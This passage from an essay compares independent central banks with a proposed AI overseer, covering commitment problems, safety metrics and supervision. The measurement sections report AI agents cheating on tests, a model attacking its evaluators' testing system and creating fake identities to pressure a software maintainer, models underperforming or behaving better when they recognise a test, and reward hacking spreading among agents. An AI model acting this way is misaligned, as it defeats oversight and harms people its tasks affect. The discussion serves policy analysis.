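Critics doubted that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1995 that the financial industry dislikes inflation and lobbies for central banks that will fight it, so a statute achieves little without such a lobby behind it. Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found independence relatively unimportant compared with a country's openness to trade and its reasons for using inflation as a tax. More recently, an abstract that Marginal Revolution posted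 in *What matters for central banks?* (2025) reports that, across 37 advanced economies, the general quality of a country's institutions was associated with good results, while central bank independence had no significant effect.

Studies that follow countries through reforms give more support to independence. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, report that most recent studies of legal changes support the view that independence reduces inflation. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), using data from 155 countries over half a century, found the strongest benefits in democracies, where central banks have to answer publicly for their decisions. The gains are slow and can be small. Research published on a European Central Bank blog, which Cyprus Mail described in *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility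 by how closely inflation matched its official target. An average reform raised credibility by 6% after ten years.

The best recent evidence comes from studying central bank governors rather than statutes. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. Using biographies and press reports, they classified 50 as politically motivated, for instance because the government forced out the old governor or installed an ally. After such a change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and growth temporarily picked up.

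That burst of growth is an observed case of the temptation the theory describes. The lasting damage depended on who took over. Long-run inflation expectations rose by a percentage point more than in a comparison group over two years when the new governor held unorthodox views, but they did not move when the new governor was an orthodox political appointee.

Bolhuis and colleagues controlled for earlier economic trends and checked that expectations of looser government budgets did not explain the results. Still, a government that ousts its central banker probably has other aims that could also affect the economy, and most of the advanced economies in the sample had no politically motivated changes of central bank head. The study is therefore better evidence about Argentina or Turkey than about Britain. It also found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and how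 often its head was replaced for political reasons. An AI overseer could likewise have strong legal independence and still have its head replaced whenever a minister was dissatisfied.

### Houses on the flood plain

Stated without its monetary detail, the argument requires three conditions. First, private parties must act on what they expect the government to do later, in ways that are hard to undo. Second, once they have acted, the government must be able to serve the public better, by the public's own standards, if it breaks its word. Third, it must be possible to give the power to someone else who would not have the same temptation.

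The AI promise most like a promise to keep inflation low is a promise to stop a dangerous model even when stopping it is expensive. Investors judge whether the government will keep that promise before they pay for data centres and training. Hospitals, banks and software companies do the same before they rebuild their operations around the model, retrain their staff and let their old systems lapse. If the government then breaks the promise, it avoids the disruption of a shutdown and keeps the model's benefits.

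Inflation is nonetheless a poor example of this problem. A government gains from inflation only if it surprises people, but it doesn't need to surprise anyone to leave a dangerous model running. Kydland and Prescott's other example, a flood plain, fits better. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on the plain, but once houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people believed the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

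An example with invented numbers shows the parallel with AI. Firms can gain 3 by reorganising around a model that exposes everyone else to an expected harm of 5. Once they have reorganised, switching the model off would cause a loss of 7. An official who cares only about total welfare will leave it on, because 5 is less than 7. The firms expect this, so they adopt the model, and society ends up 2 worse off than if they had not. They would not have adopted it if they had believed the official would switch it off.

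A strict rule would solve the commitment problem if people believed it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* states such a rule for floods: "no flood relief, period." But a government that protected its own reputation by refusing to help a flooded town would soon lose office.

Dependence on one AI model may be easier to undo than building a house on a flood plain. If customers can switch to a rival's model within a few days, they depend on AI in general rather than on one product, and the government can withdraw that product without great disruption. The temporary disabling of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is evidence against the idea that governments will never switch a model off, though a permanent shutdown would be a much harder test. The flood-plain problem gets worse as firms build more of their operations around a model, and worse still if every alternative has the same fault.

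AI oversight also differs politically from monetary policy. Wage earners and savers mostly want a low-inflation promise they can believe. But people who build on a flood plain benefit when the government cannot keep its promise not to protect them, and the developers and customers of a dangerous model would benefit similarly from an overseer that could not keep its word. An overseer with a credible threat would therefore face organised opposition from the people whose behaviour it needed to change.

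Some firms might still welcome the threat. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. If the law sets a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone, the developer can put less effort into safety, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference, and the finished product can be less safe than with no law. Suitable minimums for both sides can improve safety and raise both sides' profits, because each can rely on the other's effort. But the regulator in this model always enforces the standard it announced, and the flood plain example gives reason to doubt that a real regulator would.

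### Whether an independent overseer would be any tougher

Independence alone does not remove the temptation. An independent official with ordinary preferences would look at the hospitals, compare 5 with 7, and leave the model on. On Rogoff's argument, the government would have to appoint someone who worries more about AI disasters than the public does, and let that person make decisions the public thinks too harsh.

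Rogoff's warning that his banker does worse than the politicians when shocks are large then applies with some force. An overseer with a fixed suspicion of risk would respond badly when a model turned out to be much more useful, or much easier to make safe, than anyone had thought. Central bankers at least have decades of data on the typical size of economic shocks, but nobody has such data for frontier AI.

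The nearest comparison within central banking is financial regulation. Bailey argues that governments want a stable financial system but can be tempted to lower standards to get more lending and growth, so the case for delegating regulation is similar in principle to the case for delegating monetary policy. But Bailey calls the delegation of regulation "a less robust contract." The objective is harder to measure, and the regulated firms lobby against the rules, more loudly as memories of the last crisis fade. An AI overseer would have both difficulties, and it might have to justify strict rules before any crisis had occurred.

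Kydland and Prescott wrote that people build on the flood plain "in the absence of a law prohibiting the construction of houses" there, which suggests a simpler remedy. If a government acts before people depend on a model, it has no painful promise to keep later. It could delay the model's release, or forbid hospitals to use it for critical work until they have a fallback. That still takes political will, but far less than ordering the model shut down afterwards.

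### The European Union's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 scheduled most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The proposal left the duties on developers of general-purpose models largely unchanged, so the case concerns AI rules in general more than frontier oversight.

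At first this looks like the kind of broken promise the theory describes. A firm that had spent money preparing for August 2026 lost out to a competitor that had waited. If firms had expected Brussels to delay enforcement, they would have put off preparing, and their unreadiness would then have made enforcement on time look unreasonable, just as houses already built on a flood plain make it look unreasonable for a government to refuse flood protection.

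But the Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards firms needed to comply were late. If so, a perfectly trustworthy government might have done the same. The theory allows governments to respond to events. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, Barro and Gordon's work extends the idea of commitment to rules that specify in advance how policy should respond to shocks. A law under which the duties began a year after the standards were ready would have produced a delay without breaking a commitment. The AI Act set a date instead, so outsiders could not tell a reasonable delay from a surrender to lobbying. Critics blamed lobbying and anxiety about competition with the United States, neither of which is time inconsistency.

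Even an independent AI agency could not have prevented the postponement, because postponing required a change in the law. Central banks are in the same position, since Parliament can rewrite the Bank of England's objective. Operational independence protects how an agency applies a rule, but the European dispute was over the rule itself.

### When the state promises to be gentle

Governments can also break their word in the opposite direction, by promising light rules and tightening them once companies have invested. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In 1977 some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, arguing that a tax could not affect wells already drilled. Kydland and Prescott agreed about existing wells but pointed out that investors who expected such a tax would drill fewer new ones. In an extreme case described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences,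 a government that needs a lot of revenue and cannot bind itself will tax existing capital at 100%, so nobody saves.

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied the commitment problem in telephone companies in the 1990s. A telephone network is expensive to build, nearly worthless anywhere else, and used by millions of voters who want lower bills. Once it is built, a government can hold prices too low to repay investors, and the company will keep operating as long as it covers its running costs. Levy and Spiller found that private investment depended on restraining the regulator through limits on its discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and courts able to enforce them.

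AI companies have some of the same exposure. A state could attract data centres by promising light oversight, then demand access to the models, impose costly tests or take a share of the profits. A developer can't move its buildings and power connections, but it can copy its model weights to another country unless the state forbids it, so it can leave more easily than a telephone company. Even after training a model, though, it is still vulnerable to these demands in any market too large to abandon.

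This is a real commitment problem, but it calls for a different kind of institution from an independent central bank. Rogoff's remedy is an official with wide discretion and unusually strict views, which is roughly what an AI investor would fear most. Levy and Spiller's remedy gives the regulator less discretion. A body designed to make threats believable may therefore make it harder for investors to believe assurances.

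If the law states beforehand which test results will block a model, developers know what they are risking, and the overseer has less room to give in to pressure or to overreach. But new dangers will appear that the law did not anticipate, and tightening the rules to meet them would not be bad faith. Requiring reasons for such changes, with review by a court, would help investors distinguish them from bad faith.

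### Problems that only look like time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott described a narrower commitment problem than the one people often mean, which is any failure by politicians to do what is sensible in the long term. They said the failure they described was "not due to myopia." One way to test for it is to imagine a patient, well-informed and public-spirited government with no foreign rivals. If that government would still want to go back on its word, the problem is time inconsistency. Otherwise, the problem comes from whichever of those conditions the real government doesn't meet.

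Even specialists blur the difference between a commitment problem and political short-sightedness. Bolhuis and colleagues summarise the theory as a problem of governments with short horizons and electoral incentives, whereas Barro and Gordon gave their policymaker the same preferences as a typical citizen. Short horizons make the commitment problem worse because they weaken the fear of losing a good reputation. But a minister who ignores a danger because it will arrive after the next election would ignore it even if no company had invested on the basis of what it expected the government to do. Long terms of office, or a duty to publish risk forecasts, address this short-sightedness directly.

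Lobbying creates a different problem. In Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), the policymaker still wants the right rules but may have lost the power to impose them by the time it learns what they are. Nobody knows at first which rules are best, and the harms become clear only as people use the technology. Meanwhile the industry grows, and so do the money, jobs and public goodwill it can turn into political influence. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

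Callander suggests creating an independent agency early, since a later legislature might need a supermajority to weaken it. The proposal resembles an independent central bank, though the reasoning is not Rogoff's. In this account, creating the agency before the industry is strong matters most, and a well-insulated agency would be little use if the industry captured it. Callander also suggests keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from those with the most employees and public sympathy, which requires no independent body. The chapter offers no measurements, but its reasoning applies to AI more directly than the inflation model does.

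Rivalry between developers and between states is also a problem, and insulating a country's overseer from its own politicians does not remove pressure from abroad.

### Which of an overseer's powers need protection

Time inconsistency gives little reason to insulate inspection and testing from political control. A government that wanted to know what a model could do before anyone depended on it will usually still want to know afterwards. It may want to hide the results, which is a good reason to protect the people who publish them, but that concern is about honesty and has little to do with the commitment problem that Rogoff's conservative central banker is meant to solve.

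The commitment problem arises when an overseer has to decide whether to block a release, because the developer has already paid for training. A model that was not worth building, given its risks and its cost, can look worth releasing once the money is spent. If developers expect officials to reason this way, they will train models that a stricter government would have discouraged. A firm rule, or an official whom ministers cannot easily overrule, would help.

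The argument for independence is strongest for shutting down a model already in wide use, because the temptation to relent is greatest there. But a mistake by an unelected official would also do the most damage there, so voters have the most reason to keep that power themselves. Earlier and milder rules can reduce this conflict. If the overseer had made every hospital and bank keep a working fallback, the harm from switching off the model in the example might be 2 instead of 7. Since the expected harm from leaving it on is 5, an ordinary official with ordinary preferences would then switch it off, and the firms would expect that.

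## The lack of a single measurable target

A government that gives an independent overseer the power to block or shut down AI models will want to know whether the overseer uses that power well. An inflation target makes it fairly easy to judge how well a central bank uses its power. No available measure of AI safety could serve the same purpose, but central banks face a similar difficulty in their work on financial stability.

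### What an inflation target does

A central bank's promise of 2% inflation is easy to check, so workers and employers can plan around it. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics, which the Bank of England does not control, publishes an inflation figure every month that anyone can compare with the target. If a central bank promises only "stable prices", it is hard to show that it has broken its promise.

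The target also limits what officials may do. A central banker who thinks the country would gain from two years of 5% inflation has no authority to try it. Officials still choose how quickly to bring inflation back after a shock, but politicians have already decided what level it should return to. That makes it easier to justify leaving the remaining decisions to unelected officials.

Inflation figures are also hard to fake for long, because people can observe prices without relying on official statistics. Argentina's government published false inflation figures for years after 2007, but private economists collected prices themselves and showed that the official figures were wrong.

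### Central banks already do one job without a target

Most central banks are also responsible for financial stability, which roughly means keeping banks and markets working through a crisis. The case for independence is weaker for this role than for setting interest rates, and in his April 2026 speech Bailey found it striking how little attention economists had given the difference.

Financial stability has too many parts to measure with a single number, and it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and instability begins. Bailey says that success "comes when nothing happens."

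The two jobs also affect private interests differently. Everyone has a view on interest rates, but few firms have a clear stake in a particular decision. Financial stability policy works through many separate rules, each of which costs somebody money. Any single rule may look inessential, so the firms that pay for it can always argue for dropping it. Other government departments claim an interest, and new rules sometimes require new legislation, which involves politicians again. Bailey finds the pressure strongest when a regulator tells an individual firm what to do. An AI overseer would do this whenever it ruled on a model.

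Attention to financial stability also varies over time. Central banks relatively neglected it before the 2008 crisis and concentrated on it afterwards. Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that, as a crisis recedes, people come to believe a new era has begun, and a listener politely suggested afterwards that it was time to stop quoting Minsky.

Bailey's remedy is to describe both monetary policy and financial stability work as protecting the value of money. Monetary policy protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability work protects the assurance that it is worth the same in any bank. Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, welcomes the idea in OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step* and wants to ground it in the special nature of central bank money. But Bailey leaves open whether stable money is enough for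 a stable financial system. AI oversight lacks even this shared aim, because there is no common unit for measuring a stolen model, an engineered virus and a hacked power grid.

Central banks themselves therefore have both measurable and unmeasurable goals. An AI overseer would resemble the part of a central bank that pursues the unmeasurable ones, whose independence is harder to defend.

### Ten quiet years

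Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% under a poor overseer and 0.1% under a good one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

- 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 under the poor overseer
- 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 under the good one.

A decade without a catastrophe is only about 1.09 times as likely under the good overseer as under the poor one. Someone who began with even odds would end the decade 52% confident that the overseer was good. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely in any given year under the poor overseer, but the overseer's purpose is to prevent one.

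A central bank produces 120 monthly inflation readings over the same decade. Suppose inflation would average 2% under a good central bank and 3% under a poor one, with a standard deviation of one percentage point around either average. If the readings average 2%, and each counts as independent evidence, they favour the good central bank by about 10²⁶ to 1. This greatly overstates the evidence, because each reading covers a whole year of price changes and so overlaps with others. But even if the 120 readings are worth only ten independent ones, they still favour the good central bank by about 150 to 1. Central banks at least have a record to debate, although luck can distort it. Before 2019, for example, freer trade probably made central banks look more capable than they were.

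Counting near misses might give an AI overseer a measurable target. If a poor overseer allowed one a year on average and a good one allowed one a decade, a decade with a single near miss would be about 800 times as likely under the good overseer. This works only if near misses have the same causes as catastrophes and somebody counts them honestly.

### Counting incidents

Existing counts of AI incidents differ widely. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and took steps to conceal something. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, counts 3,607 incidents. The project collects unverified complaints from public posts and uses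 an AI model to classify them. It rates 41% as negligible and 121, or about 3%, as severe.

An overseer could choose one definition and require companies to report every case, but the companies would still know about incidents first. For example, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about this many months before the public did.

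The incident count would also rise as more people used agents, even if each agent became safer. Incidents per million tasks would be a better measure, but only the companies know how many tasks their agents perform. Worse, an overseer that inspected more thoroughly would find more incidents, so judging it by a low count would reward it for inspecting less.

Because many incident reports come from ordinary use, they are less vulnerable than test results to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

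### Capability indices

A capability index measures how much models can do. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Its formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows from educational testing, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

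This is more careful than most AI measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that researchers often design benchmarks without a formal notion of validity or reliability. But the index can only be as good as its benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch had reviewed eight more benchmarks, graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

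The index also needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, because Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and models keep mastering the old ones. Epoch recalculates the index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart gave it 169 in October. Lee also gave it separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, a difference that the single score hides.

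High scores don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for an employee. One reason for such gaps is that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT.

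Developers now want high test scores, but if a high score triggered inspections or delayed a release, they would want low ones and could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A model that recognised such a test might also underperform without being told to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

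A capability index is more useful for deciding which models to inspect most closely than for judging an overseer. Even a perfect index would not measure how well the overseer is doing, because a very capable model may be safe, and few people want an overseer to hold capability at a fixed level as a central bank tries to hold inflation.

### How often agents cheat in tests

A cheating rate comes closer to measuring safety. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

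*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large probably reflects something real, but smaller ones may not. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the danger measured. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

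Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the test harder for outsiders to criticise. The company funds its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The cheating is difficult to catch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for it in cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models did not help much, since they called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

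In one AISI test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system. The attempt failed, but a test that the model being tested may attack is very different from a price index.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. During another AISI test in July 2026, a Claude model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

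Agents can also behave differently in teams than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those shown no earlier work. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone is therefore weak evidence that they will rarely cheat in a team.

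### The share of safety cases accepted

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and oil platforms in Britain must have one. If AI developers had to submit safety cases, an overseer could publish the share it accepted.

The acceptance rate for safety cases would be nearly useless as a target. A rate of 95% could mean that developers prepare well or that the overseer approves almost anything. The overseer could reach any rate by changing how strict it is, and developers could raise the rate by submitting only their easiest cases. Test results in a safety case would also be unreliable if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

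An accepted safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

### Why a bad target can be worse than none

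In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Britain provided an example in the early 1980s, when the government set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. The money supply grew much faster than planned, but inflation fell.

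Britain eventually targeted inflation itself. Inflation targets suffer less from Goodhart's law because low inflation is close to what the public wants, so a central bank that hits the target has mostly done its job. All the candidate AI targets are proxies, as the money supply was for inflation, and an overseer cannot target catastrophes directly because they are too rare to give a usable measure.

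Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a worker has two tasks that are equally tiring per hour, and the employer can measure only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, an hour on it earns the worker more, so the worker shifts effort to it from the other task. When both tasks matter, flat pay can produce better results than the bonus, provided the worker will do some work without one.

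Suppose an overseer's staff divide ten hours equally between running standard tests and looking for dangers nobody has anticipated. If the value of their work is the product of the hours spent on each, it is 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for completed tests then leads them to work 12 hours, with 11 spent on tests and one on looking for unanticipated dangers. The value falls to 11 × 1 = 11, although the staff are working harder and every published figure has improved.

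The neglect of financial stability before 2008 fits this pattern, since central banks had a published number for inflation and none for stability. Bailey attributes the neglect to priorities that shift with conditions, which is compatible with this explanation. Either way, an AI overseer that faced dismissal or budget cuts based on a single proxy would have good reason to neglect whatever the proxy left out.

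### Regulators that manage without an inflation target

Other regulators of rare disasters have found partial substitutes. Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. The American guideline is one in 10,000 per reactor. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and multiply by the chance that each safety system then fails. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators fail to start one time in 1,000 and the last backup fails one time in ten, that route to an accident has a yearly probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 200,000. Engineers then add the probabilities of all the routes to get the core damage frequency.

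Estimating the risk of an accident at a nuclear plant requires failure rates for parts such as pumps and generators, which engineers have. The estimate also has to allow for failures that share a cause, as when the 2011 tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima at once. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the safeguards around an AI model, and a model, unlike a pump, might search for ways around them.

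Nuclear regulators can also check their estimates against a large shared record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five cores. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate in the American guideline, though the reactors differed greatly in design. An overseer of frontier AI could not pool experience on anything like this scale, because there are only a few developers.

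Bank supervisors offer a closer model. They mostly judge whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks, and examine the underlying data when something looks wrong. They don't need to estimate the chance of disaster, but they have a great deal of discretion, including whether to wait. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

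Both kinds of regulator keep some autonomy. British ministers, for example, generally cannot tell the nuclear regulator how to decide a particular case. So a regulator can be independent without a numerical target. But bank supervision is less protected from politicians than interest-rate decisions are, even within the same central bank, partly because its success is hard to measure.

### Several indicators and a duty to explain

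An AI overseer could publish several indicators instead of choosing one target. One could be the number of serious incidents per million tasks, which would reflect ordinary use. Another could be results on tests that an outside body keeps rewriting, which would be harder to train for than fixed ones. Faking improvement on all the indicators would be harder than faking it on one.

The most useful indicator might be how often the overseer catches planted faults. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating, so the benchmark builds known opportunities to cheat into its tasks, which lets a computer reliably detect when an agent takes one. An independent tester could likewise hide known problems in the material that an overseer reviews.

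Suppose a good overseer catches 90% of planted faults and a poor one catches 70%. If a tester plants one fault a month for ten years and the overseer catches 108 of the 120, the results favour the good overseer by more than a million to one. Such tests would give the public something like the monthly evidence it has about inflation. But testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and an overseer might be excellent at finding those and still miss a new kind of danger.

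Several indicators would also limit the overseer's discretion less than a single target would. Some will usually have improved, and the overseer could emphasise those. Even an honest overseer would have to decide how much a fall in cheating should count against a rise in incidents, and no formula would settle how much risk the public should tolerate. The Fed already relies on this kind of judgement for employment, where it has no numerical goal, but its inflation target still constrains it.

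A duty to explain would help, and Bailey thinks central banks owe fuller explanations of their work on financial stability because that objective is less precisely defined. But outsiders can test an explanation only if they can see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An AI overseer would often have to withhold evidence for the same reason, and sometimes for national security.

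Published indicators could support an overseer's independence in testing and reporting, because planted faults would reveal poor work by the overseer fairly quickly. They offer much less support for letting the overseer shut down a widely used model on its own authority, because the public could see the losses the shutdown caused but might never learn whether it had prevented any harm.

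## Holding the lever versus supervising those who hold it

A central bank sets its interest rate itself, whereas an AI overseer would have to tell a company to shut down a model and then check that it had. A custodian holds and operates the lever, as a central bank does with the money it issues, while a supervisor watches the people who hold the lever and gives them orders. The Fed is a custodian when it sets interest rates and a supervisor when it examines banks. Nearly all proposed AI overseers would only be supervisors.

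### How the Fed moves an interest rate

Commercial banks keep accounts at the Fed and use the balances, called reserves, to pay one another. Only the Fed can create reserves. It does so by crediting a bank's account, for example when it buys a government bond. The Fed pays interest on reserves at a rate it chooses.

Suppose the Fed has been paying 4% and its officials vote to pay 4.25%.

1. The Fed announces the new rate and starts paying it the next day. It needs no bank's agreement, because it is changing the terms of its own accounts.
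2. A bank that was lending spare reserves overnight at about 4% can now earn 4.25% by leaving them at the Fed, without risk, so it stops lending for less.
3. Any bank that can still borrow for less than 4.25% has a reason to do so and keep the money at the Fed for a profit. Competition among these banks pushes the cheaper rates up.
4. Some lenders, such as money market funds, cannot earn interest on reserves. The Fed offers to borrow from them overnight at a slightly lower rate, so they need not accept much less from anyone else.

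Within about a day, overnight rates across the market rise by roughly a quarter of a point. A bank could go on lending at 4%, but it would earn less than the Fed would pay it. It would gain nothing by misleading the Fed, since the Fed doesn't need to know anything about a bank's business to pay it interest.

The Fed directly controls only the step its officials vote on, which happens when and as they decide. Mortgage rates depend partly on what lenders expect over many years, and banks are often slow to raise the rates they pay depositors.

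### How an order would reach an AI model

Now suppose an AI overseer wants a company to stop running an unreleased model that can break into electricity networks. The company owns the weights and the computers, employs the people who understand the model, and has most of the information about it. The overseer could run into trouble at each of these points:

1. It may not know that the model exists. What governments know about these systems is largely what companies have chosen to disclose, as Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out. A June 2026 executive order created a framework for American developers to share models with federal evaluators, but Koonin (2026) notes that it is voluntary.
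2. The company selects the evidence. It could hand over a weaker version of the model than its own engineers use, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone.
3. The overseer may run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework that requires a federal evaluation before release but lets the developer go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline.
4. The company can ask a court to suspend the order, and lobby politicians while the judges consider it.
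5. The order may be too narrow. If it names one model, the company might keep running a slightly retrained copy, or a smaller model that learned from the original's outputs.
6. The company's engineers carry out the order. They have to stop every running copy, including any in rented data centres abroad, and the overseer has to rely largely on the company's own logs to confirm that they did.

Anthropic's decision to restrict its most capable model in April 2026 shows how much depends on the company. Its internal tests had found that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover software flaws faster than any existing tool. On 7 April, the Treasury secretary and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, briefed the heads of five large banks about the model, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Powell's committee could change overnight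 interest rates within a day, but it had no comparable control over the model.

### Why bank supervision is the nearer comparison

Bank supervisors depend on private firms in the same way. The legal historian Peter Conti-Brown describes supervision as shared risk management, in which bankers keep control of everyday risks and the government cannot escape responsibility for the remaining risk. Similarly, a frontier AI developer decides each day what to train and run, and the public suffers much of the harm if something goes badly wrong.

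Bank supervisors have never settled how to behave in this position. In Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), Conti-Brown describes an argument that arose after a whistleblower revealed cosy dealings between the New York Fed and Goldman Sachs. Senator Elizabeth Warren said supervisors should be "cops on the beat". William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, preferred to call them fire wardens, who put out the fire before asking who was smoking. An AI overseer would need some of the fire warden's attitude, because a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

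An AI overseer would also need penalties it was willing to use. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that the federal official who began supervising national banks in the 1860s could close a bank that broke the law but could do little else. Since closing a bank could deprive businesses of credit, he often let violations pass. In 1966 Congress authorised orders to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it authorised fines. An AI overseer that could only order shutdowns would face the same difficulty, and companies would know that it did.

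Banks also need things that only the state provides, such as a charter, deposit insurance and emergency loans. This gives their supervisors a hold over them even when no specific rule applies. AI developers have no equivalent need, so a government that wanted to supervise them would have to create one.

### Continuous supervision of AI companies

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes banning companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff at any level. They would start with informal advice, but could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to cover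 large developers as companies, not particular models or uses, which would help when an order names the wrong model.

Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work, argues that supervision must be continuous, because a company can create serious risks by using a model internally long before any release, and inspectors who arrived only at launch would miss them. His template is the Fed, which in 2014 assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. He counts only three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so teams of the same size would total 45 to 120 supervisors, a very small agency by federal standards.

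The small number of companies makes close supervision affordable but also makes it easier for them to win over their supervisors. The Washington Examiner contrasts the handful of AI developers with the more than 3,200 firms that FINRA oversees. A supervisor who spends years inside one company may come to see its problems as the company does, or hope to work there. Wills acknowledges this danger. Bank supervisors try to limit it by rotating staff between firms and examining the same issue at several firms at once. With only three firms, though, rotating staff soon return to the firm where they started.

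### What supervisors did about Silicon Valley Bank

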